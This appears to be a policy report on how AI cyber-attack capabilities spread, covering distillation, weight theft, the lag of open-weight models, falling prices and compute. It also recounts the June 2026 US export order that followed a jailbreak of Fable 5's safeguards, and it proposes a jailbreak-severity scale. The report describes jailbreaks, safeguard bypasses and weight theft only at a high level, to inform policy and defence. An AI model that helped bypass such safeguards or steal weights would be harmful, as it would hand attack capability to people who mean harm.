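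Distillation requires many answers from the stronger model, a reasonably good model to train on them, and the chips for training. It saves the copier a lot of research, because the answers show what good work looks like. Developers slow it down by looking for customers who seem to be harvesting answers. Safeguards that block questions about exploits may also help, because they leave the copier few answers on that subject to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker than American models at cyber attacks. That is plausible but unproven, since Moonshot may just have trained K3 mostly on other things.

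A thief who steals a model's weights gets its full capability at once and can run it without the developer's monitoring. The thief needs a way into the developer's network or an employee willing to help, and then enough chips to run the model. The file's size is only a small obstacle, since 1,400 gigabytes takes about three hours to copy at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast office connection. Nobody can estimate how long a capability typically takes to spread through theft, because the developer may not notice the theft and the thief has good reason to hide it.

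Developers also reach the same ability independently. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached roughly the same level at cyber attacks within weeks of each other. Companies with less money and fewer chips take longer. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight reasoning model, R1, four months later. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that on its own tests open models had not caught up with o1 after 11 months. Once a leading company has shown that something works, others can quickly build a rough version but may take much longer to match the original.

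More companies can now do this. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meituan, best known in China for food delivery, had trained LongCat-2.0, a model that performed at the level of OpenAI's and Anthropic's February releases. Meituan says it used only Chinese chips. Developers can also improve a model without training a new one from scratch. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and announced the stronger GLM-5.3 in August. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai kept the same base model and got the entire improvement from post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a general text model into a useful agent.

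### Why efficiency helps leaders as well as followers

Falling costs bring an AI capability to more people, but they also help the leading companies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that getting more out of the same computing power has two effects. An access effect lets more actors afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect gives every actor more performance for the same money. The biggest investor therefore reaches a new capability first, and has moved on to a better one by the time smaller investors reach it.

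A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose performance depends on computing power multiplied by efficiency, and a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power. If efficiency triples every year and neither buys more chips, the follower needs 2.1 years to reach the leader's present level. In general,

delay in years = log R / log g

where R is the leader's computing power divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the delay would shrink to one year. But the leader would still have ten times the follower's effective computing power at every moment. A short delay is therefore compatible with a large and permanent difference in what the two can do.

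OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months later. K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's general capability index against 150 for GPT-5, a difference within the margin of error. By Epoch's estimates, K2.5 used about an eleventh as much training compute. Training efficiency would have had to grow about 170-fold a year to explain this alone, which is hard to believe. Moonshot probably also learned from the leaders in other ways, or else Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's training compute, which it labels speculative, is too high.

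If leaders get new abilities first, they will usually discover the dangerous ones first too. Defenders can use the time before others catch up to fix their systems, provided the leaders tell them what they have found. The longer the delay, the more defenders can fix.

### Testing Kimi K3

In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was already available as a hosted model, and Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July. TechInformed reports that Moonshot did so under a custom licence.

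One of the tests was ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Models get credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading memory that should be off limits. The last step is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run anything on the target. K3 scored 32% but never reached the last step. The previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 24%. The other test was The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had first completed in April.

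| Result | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that reached arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

K3 looks further behind on some results than on others. K3, an open-weight model, completed the network attack about three months after the first model did. But it was far from doing so reliably. It succeeded only once, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. It was even further behind on exploits.

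The comparison with the closed models is also somewhat artificial, because AISI and CAISI switched off those models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's own safeguards stopped neither the exploit work nor the network attack, so an attacker might well get further with K3 even though it is the weaker model. But K3 was tested on the same small, undefended network that Mythos Preview took over, so its success is little evidence of how it would perform against a well-protected one.

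### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several groups have measured the delay, and their results are fairly close:

| What the test measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| General capability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Separate cyber skills, April and June 2026 models | 4 to 5 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
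| Length of cyber task a model can finish | 5.7 months |
| Cyber capability, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |

The two general figures are Epoch AI's, from the same index as above. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and looks for the last date on which the best closed model was not better at the 5% significance level. This test gives the open-weight model the benefit of the doubt. When Epoch AI requires the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rises from four months to six.

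AISI tested models on separate cyber skills and on simulated networks. In its tests of most 2025 models, open-weight models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be closing. But AISI warned that the closed models it compared were from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had seen. Nobody yet knew how quickly open-weight models would match those jumps.

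The October figure from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is the first good evidence of how the gap between open and closed models has changed since April. It puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index, so the gap did not close and may have widened a little. GLM-5.3 also built Firefox exploits from patches that users had not yet received, succeeding against six versions of the browser at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had reported Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits in April. The tasks were different, but the half year between the two reports is consistent with the index.

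Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 are better than that. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed those two but beat every other model Z.ai tested. If Z.ai used the public version of Fable 5, its safeguards may have passed some requests to a weaker model, which would lower its score. It is still plausible that GLM-5.3 compares better with the leading models at finding flaws than at exploiting them, since the ability to find flaws seems to spread sooner.

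Most of these delays are probably too short. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would lengthen Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight. Private tests can overstate the gap, though, because testers often run open models through outside hosting firms whose bugs can make the models look worse than they are. The leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, and no index can include a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

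Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and an attacker with months to spend on one could do better. Measuring the lag in months can also give the wrong impression of how much it matters. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 as capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A firm that wants an ordinary software migration, or a thief who wants to break into an ordinary website, may not need a newer model.

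### What a $6,000 job might cost later

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates how quickly prices fall by tracking the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a 13-fold drop each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 cost 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

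At that rate, the $6,000 migration from the earlier example would cost about $460 after one year and $36 after two. The pace varies a good deal by subject and by how long ago models first reached the score:

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7-fold (scores that models reached two years ago) | $1,280 | $270 |
| 7-fold (slowest estimate for games) | $860 | $120 |
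| 13-fold (average) | $460 | $36 |
| 19-fold (fastest estimate for mathematics) | $320 | $17 |

After models first reach a score, the price of achieving it initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, the price falls fastest around the time the ability is spreading to other developers.

The $36 estimate may be badly wrong, because price falls measured on tests may not carry over to a migration. A small, cheap model may match o3 on multiple-choice questions and still fail at a change that spans fifty files. Much of the cost of a long job comes from retries, rereading and failed tests, and a weaker model has more of them. Estimates differ even within mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work by Erol and colleagues that found the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a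 year on one test and 3.23-fold on another. Some of the fall may not come from technical progress. The economist Nils Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies are losing money, so investors may be covering part of the cost.

AISI's cyber tests offer a check using tasks closer to real work. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. That 2.5-fold fall is very close to what a rate of 13-fold a year would produce in four months. But Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a 45-fold fall. Both comparisons use advertised prices and cover only tasks easy enough for the models to solve every time. They suggest that prices fall very fast, but don't establish a particular rate.

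A company would also save less than the table implies, because engineers' time isn't getting 13 times cheaper. If engineers spend half an hour reviewing each of the 2,000 batches, the migration would cost $106,000 now and still about $100,000 in two years, while a thief who skips the review would get the full saving.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because the leaders' models are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This is a good argument about who will win customers, but it offers little reassurance about misuse, since the lower price of a monitored model doesn't matter to an attacker who wants an unmonitored one.

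### Who has the computing power?

The strongest results often take far more computing power than an ordinary run. The Decoder reports that when safety researchers at Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million on cyber tasks, the length of task it could finish rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which made it look like a newer model. Having plenty of chips can therefore partly make up for having a weaker model, and even the best model won't perform at its best without them.

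A criminal gang could still afford ten million tokens, but probably not a run as large as OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes problem, which used 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Together those agents could have worked 880,000 hours. Bun's agents cost roughly $10 an hour each if they all ran throughout, and at that rate the OpenAI run would have cost almost $9 million. This is only a rough guess, because OpenAI's agents may have been far more expensive than Bun's. A state could pay that much, but it would also have to find someone willing to sell it that much computing power.

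Most of that power is in a few places. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) describes trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. That is about one month of computing spending for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the *Publications* page.

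*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running agents also depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, which raw computing speed doesn't measure. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models, or billions using cheaper ones.

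More capacity doesn't by itself spread the ability more evenly. Suppose a small state has 1% of the leader's capacity and both grow 4.6-fold in a year. The state will then have 4.6% of what the leader has today, which may be enough for a job that was out of reach before, but it will still have only 1% of the leader's new capacity. Pilz, Heim and Brown's argument about efficiency applies to chips in much the same way.

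Scarce chips may keep most actors from searching all the world's important software for flaws at once, or from running a research programme with thousands of agents. But they do very little to stop someone who wants one exploit. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits cost about as much as a laptop, and AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2.

### How long does a lead last?

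A lead over another top company can be as short as a few weeks, as it was in April. For cyber skills, the lead over models that anyone can download is probably six to nine months. The latest measurement, six to seven months, is a reasonable lower end, and the upper end allows for public tests that overstate what open-weight models can do. The lead in some individual abilities will fall outside that range. K3 completed AISI's simpler network once after a lag of only three months, while open developers took more than 11 months to match o1's reasoning on some tests. A lead in running thousands of agents at once could last for years, because it depends on who owns the chips.

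The same range gives a rough forecast for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to take it over, and Epoch AI reports that Astra was already setting records by 12 September. Counting from then, an open-weight model should take over the network between about March and June 2027. The date could easily be later, because Astra's result was another large jump and open-weight models had not caught up with the best closed models' exploit skills by July.

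Theft of the weights would end a lead immediately. Publication of a strong model by one of the leading companies would have nearly the same effect, and cheaper post-training would let smaller developers improve their existing models without buying many more chips. A lead would last longer if companies kept their best models private, because other developers couldn't query those models to distil them. It would also last longer if the next abilities needed much more computing power to run.

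How fast a capability spreads depends a good deal on Chinese developers, who publish the best open-weight models. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, Axios reported that the company was giving access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI was counting GLM-5.3 among the open-weight models, so the restriction delayed its open release by at most about two months. If Z.ai or Moonshot kept their strongest cyber models closed for longer, the rest of the world would have to wait for another developer to catch up and release its weights.

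## What did the US government do to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards. No court ruled on whether the order was legal.

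### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched the models on Tuesday, 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, gave officials a report by its researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

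Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and didn't explain the threat. If the official is right, Anthropic had most of a day to act and chose not to, but if the 1 p.m. call was the first clear warning, it had only 90 minutes to decide.

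President Trump signed off on the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, spoke by phone with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to a Politico story cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

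The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if it didn't comply. He didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including those who worked in the United States or for Anthropic. Only US citizens and permanent residents were exempt.

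Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, since email addresses and payment cards don't show citizenship. Checking the person who logs in wouldn't have been enough either. As Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out, many firms build a model into internal tools that send it requests from any employee who uses them. By about 10 p.m., Fable 5's users had lost access.

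### From shutdown to return

The Commerce Department kept the letter private, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Two days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

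On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The controls on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

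Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because officials could vet a hundred known organisations but not the millions of people who might sign up for Fable 5.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. It had been available for less than four days before the shutdown and was then offline for more than 18 days. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

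### Was the bypass serious?

David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had previously run the White House's AI policy, gave the administration's side in a post on 13 June, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic fixed the bypass. He also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, since it presented itself as a safety-first company and had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

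Other officials also blamed the company's attitude, and one complained of its "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that the flaws it had uncovered were minor and already known. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same work. The company also argued that every model on the market has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

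Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending a system normally ask. A group of other cybersecurity experts wrote to the government urging it to reverse the order.

Anthropic has the stronger argument about Amazon's report itself. The evidence is somewhat one-sided, because Anthropic ran the comparison with other models and chose to show Moussouris the report, but the government has published nothing that contradicts it. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

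Officials could accept all this and still worry that somebody would soon find a worse bypass, since Amazon's researchers had found theirs within about two days of the launch. The Amazon bypass is poor evidence that a serious one was close, because Anthropic's filters also block many requests that are probably harmless. But a serious one may still have been close, especially as British government testers had made some progress towards a universal jailbreak before the launch.

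*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a deeper disagreement about when a government should control a model. One view, which Anthropic relied on, is that it should act only if the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't. The other is that a dangerous ability is reason enough, even if other models have it too, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second view, but warns that almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive.

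The administration's position was somewhere between the two. An official told Axios that other models didn't count as national-security threats because they fell below the bar that Mythos had set. This would explain why the government didn't act against GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws. Officials seem to have cared less about what the bypass had released than about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed completely. That concern is reasonable, but it applied equally on 9 June, when the government let the launch go ahead.

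Some people suspected instead that the order was retaliation. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection. Retaliation may have made some officials readier to act, but it doesn't explain why Amazon, which had billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic, raised the alarm. It also fits badly with the government lifting the controls within three weeks.

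### The South Korean partner

Officials had already clashed with Anthropic over who could use Mythos. In early June the company added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. The White House soon asked Anthropic to remove SK Telecom, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic did so immediately. The concern was about SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in China, including in semiconductors. SK Telecom itself has only seven employees there.

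The incident weakened the administration's confidence in Anthropic's ability to manage sensitive technology, according to a Washington Post story cited in The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. Semafor, relying on a single source, reported that the White House issued the June order partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass.

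Worry about foreign partners would explain two odd features of the order. First, it covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although a way around Fable 5's safeguards hardly matters for Mythos 5, whose users already had the cyber abilities those safeguards block. Second, it applied only to foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the bypass just as easily. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, every American subscriber would have kept access to Fable 5 with the bypass unfixed.

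But there are simpler explanations. The two products share one underlying model, so officials in a hurry may have put both in the same letter. They may have targeted foreigners because they were using export law, which restricts foreign access to technology. The South Korean episode probably made officials less willing to trust Anthropic's account of the bypass, but there is little evidence that it directly caused the order.

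### The legal basis

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for exports it could previously make without one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can issue such a letter privately and without consulting the public, and the letter can take effect immediately. Just Security notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

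The process involves few checks inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter.

Kessler also denied that Amazon had prompted the order. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House. The letter went out less than a day after Amazon's first reported call, which left little time for an independent evaluation of the bypass.

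Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions that the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules made under that act, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

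If an American firm were about to sell radio-signal analysis software to a distributor in a neutral country, and BIS learned that the distributor supplied Russian military intelligence, BIS could write to the firm that afternoon and require a licence for the sale. The June order used the same power, but lawyers noted that it was new in what it controlled, what it counted as an export and whom it covered.

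The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item. Plans for a missile engine count because they help someone build the engine. Lutnick treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as controlled technology, but his letter didn't identify any item that either model was required for. A Biden administration rule would have controlled model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration dropped it in 2025. Mayer Brown says the department had never controlled a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code.

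Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested that the model's answers might count as technology if they contained what someone needs to build controlled hacking tools. This is a more natural reading of the rules, because a working exploit is much more like a blueprint than a chatbot is. But as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. Most of those answers also didn't exist yet.

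**Treating remote access as an export.** Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, an American chip firm that shows secret designs to a Chinese engineer in Texas has exported them to China. But someone who uses Fable 5 only sends and receives text, and never sees the weights or the code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

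The department could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities through its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that engineers can also work backwards from ordinary finished software to something like its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that software as a deemed export. In January, the House also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if the department clearly had that power already.

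The argument for control is much stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Controlling only the weights would have affected those employees but not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein notes that it might also have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the bypass.

Section 744.22 concerns the military-intelligence services of listed countries, but the order applied to every foreigner, including a Canadian accountant. The department's best defence is that the rule covers diversion, where an item sold to a harmless buyer ends up with a dangerous one, and Anthropic couldn't be sure who was behind each account. That reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service that a spy might find useful. Mayer Brown accepts that there was some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls a licence requirement for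 every foreign person unprecedented.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public. Now that the letter is public, the order looks legally vulnerable, especially on remote access. The department would have had to explain why its own published advice on that point no longer applied.

Anthropic's position also had a weakness. The regulations exempt software that is widely available to the public, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that this exemption might have covered Fable 5. But Anthropic's customers never received a copy of the model. Although this supports the argument that Anthropic exported nothing, it undermines the argument that the company published the model.

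### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Before any of this was settled, a customer sued the government. Legion LegalTech, a startup that makes litigation software, filed the case in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would also seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it, The Next Web (2026) reported.

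MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) describes Legion's main claim, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the models or their answers were informational materials, which American sanctions law protects from some restrictions so that ideas can move freely.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying the suit had always been about more than one company. She argued that every firm that builds on American AI still faces the threat of sudden disruption. As Legion's lawyer, she had reason to say this, but nothing in the outcome prevents the department from sending another such letter. A future customer could raise the same arguments and might well run into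 the same problem, since a judge can't easily rule on an order that lasts less than three weeks.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a user who tried 100 times would still have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. But Anthropic's monitoring is meant to catch repeated attempts, and the company says the answers that get past the classifier aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

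The stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some of this is hard to avoid because attackers are so rare. If one coding request in 100,000 comes from an attacker, a filter that catches it but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests would block about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests, so users usually get a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

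The new filter probably improved security only slightly, because the original bypass seems to have offered attackers little, but it gave officials the fix that Sacks had demanded. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic also promised to work more closely with the government, building on the voluntary scheme in an executive order of 2 June. When a new model significantly advances abilities that matter for national security, selected agencies will get early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic's engineers will help with the testing. The company will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government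 research.

Early access might not have prevented the June dispute. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Amazon's bypass still came to light. Faster communication might have helped more, since much of the officials' anger was about how Anthropic responded when they raised the problem. The company has since set up a team to watch around the clock for reports of new jailbreaks, and a programme for outside researchers to submit them.

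### A scale for jailbreaks

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What gives a high score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can do things that existing tools, including other public models, don't allow |
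| Breadth | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the formula seems to understate the danger, for example when a narrow jailbreak reveals a severe, previously unknown flaw in widely used software.

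Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in common logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

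By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's bypass would also have scored zero, because weaker public models could produce everything it did. The scale therefore assumes Anthropic's position in the June dispute. An official who thinks a dangerous ability justifies control even when other models have it would reject that score, and one who doubted Anthropic's tests would score the bypass differently.

Comparing each jailbreak with what is already available makes sense for deciding which one to fix first, but it could hide an industry-wide problem. Suppose five companies' models all have a similar jailbreak that helps attackers write exploits. Each company could score its own jailbreak at zero because the other four models offer the same help, even though attackers would be much better off than if all five companies had fixed theirs. Anthropic could avoid this by comparing a jailbroken model only with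 other models whose safeguards are working, but then a jailbreak could score high even if attackers could easily get the same help from a competitor's jailbroken model.

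## Why use security powers and not ordinary product rules?

The US government used security powers against Fable 5 mainly because they were already available, while no ordinary law let it take an AI model off the market. Ordinary product rules also suit a broadly capable model poorly, because the main worry is that it will work well for someone who means harm. But explosives, pathogens and some medicines raise much the same worry, and the government regulates them under public laws, so the type of danger only partly explains the choice.

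### How product regulation works

Suppose a company sells a pressure cooker whose lid can come off while the pot is full of steam. Everyone knows what a cooker is for, so they can agree that the lid is defective. A public standard requires lids to stay locked until the pressure drops, and a laboratory can test whether this one does. A customer who gets burned can sue, and the company will usually recall the cookers voluntarily. If it refuses, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods, can order a recall, though it must normally offer the company a hearing first.

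Makers of medicines and aircraft also need approval before they sell their products. A drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its drug is safe and effective for a named disease, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each airliner design before it carries passengers. Approval works only if the agency can measure the risks in advance and stop a firm that skips the tests.

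Fable 5 has no equivalent of the named disease, because its users keep finding new uses for it. As far as anyone knows, Amazon's bypass had hurt nobody. Officials also couldn't say the model had failed a published standard, because none existed.

### Do other dangerous goods pose the same problems?

A model that writes a working exploit is doing what a good coding tool does, but for the wrong person, so Amazon's researchers didn't complain that Fable 5 worked badly. Dynamite also works equally well for a quarry and a bomber. American law deals with this by licensing people who buy explosives, checking their backgrounds and requiring secure storage. Pharmacies require a prescription for opioid painkillers. Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use, is much like an explosives licence. This approach is harder to apply to Fable 5, because honest programmers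 and thieves buy the same subscription, and hundreds of millions of people have access to the model, whereas few people need dynamite.

Attacks also hurt people who never bought the product, such as the patients of a hospital whose files ransomware has locked. Courts have long let injured bystanders sue manufacturers, for example when an airliner crashes into a house, but the hospital would find it harder to sue an AI developer. It would first have to find out which model the attackers had used, if any, and exploits have nothing like the serial numbers that often let investigators trace a broken aircraft part to its maker. It would then have to persuade a court to hold the developer responsible for somebody else's crime.

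Misuse is deliberate, and the people behind it adapt. Unlike a crack in an aircraft wing, which doesn't change to evade inspection, someone trying to jailbreak a model will try another wording when the first one fails. A safety certificate can therefore go out of date almost at once. Amazon reported its bypass within three days of Fable 5's launch.

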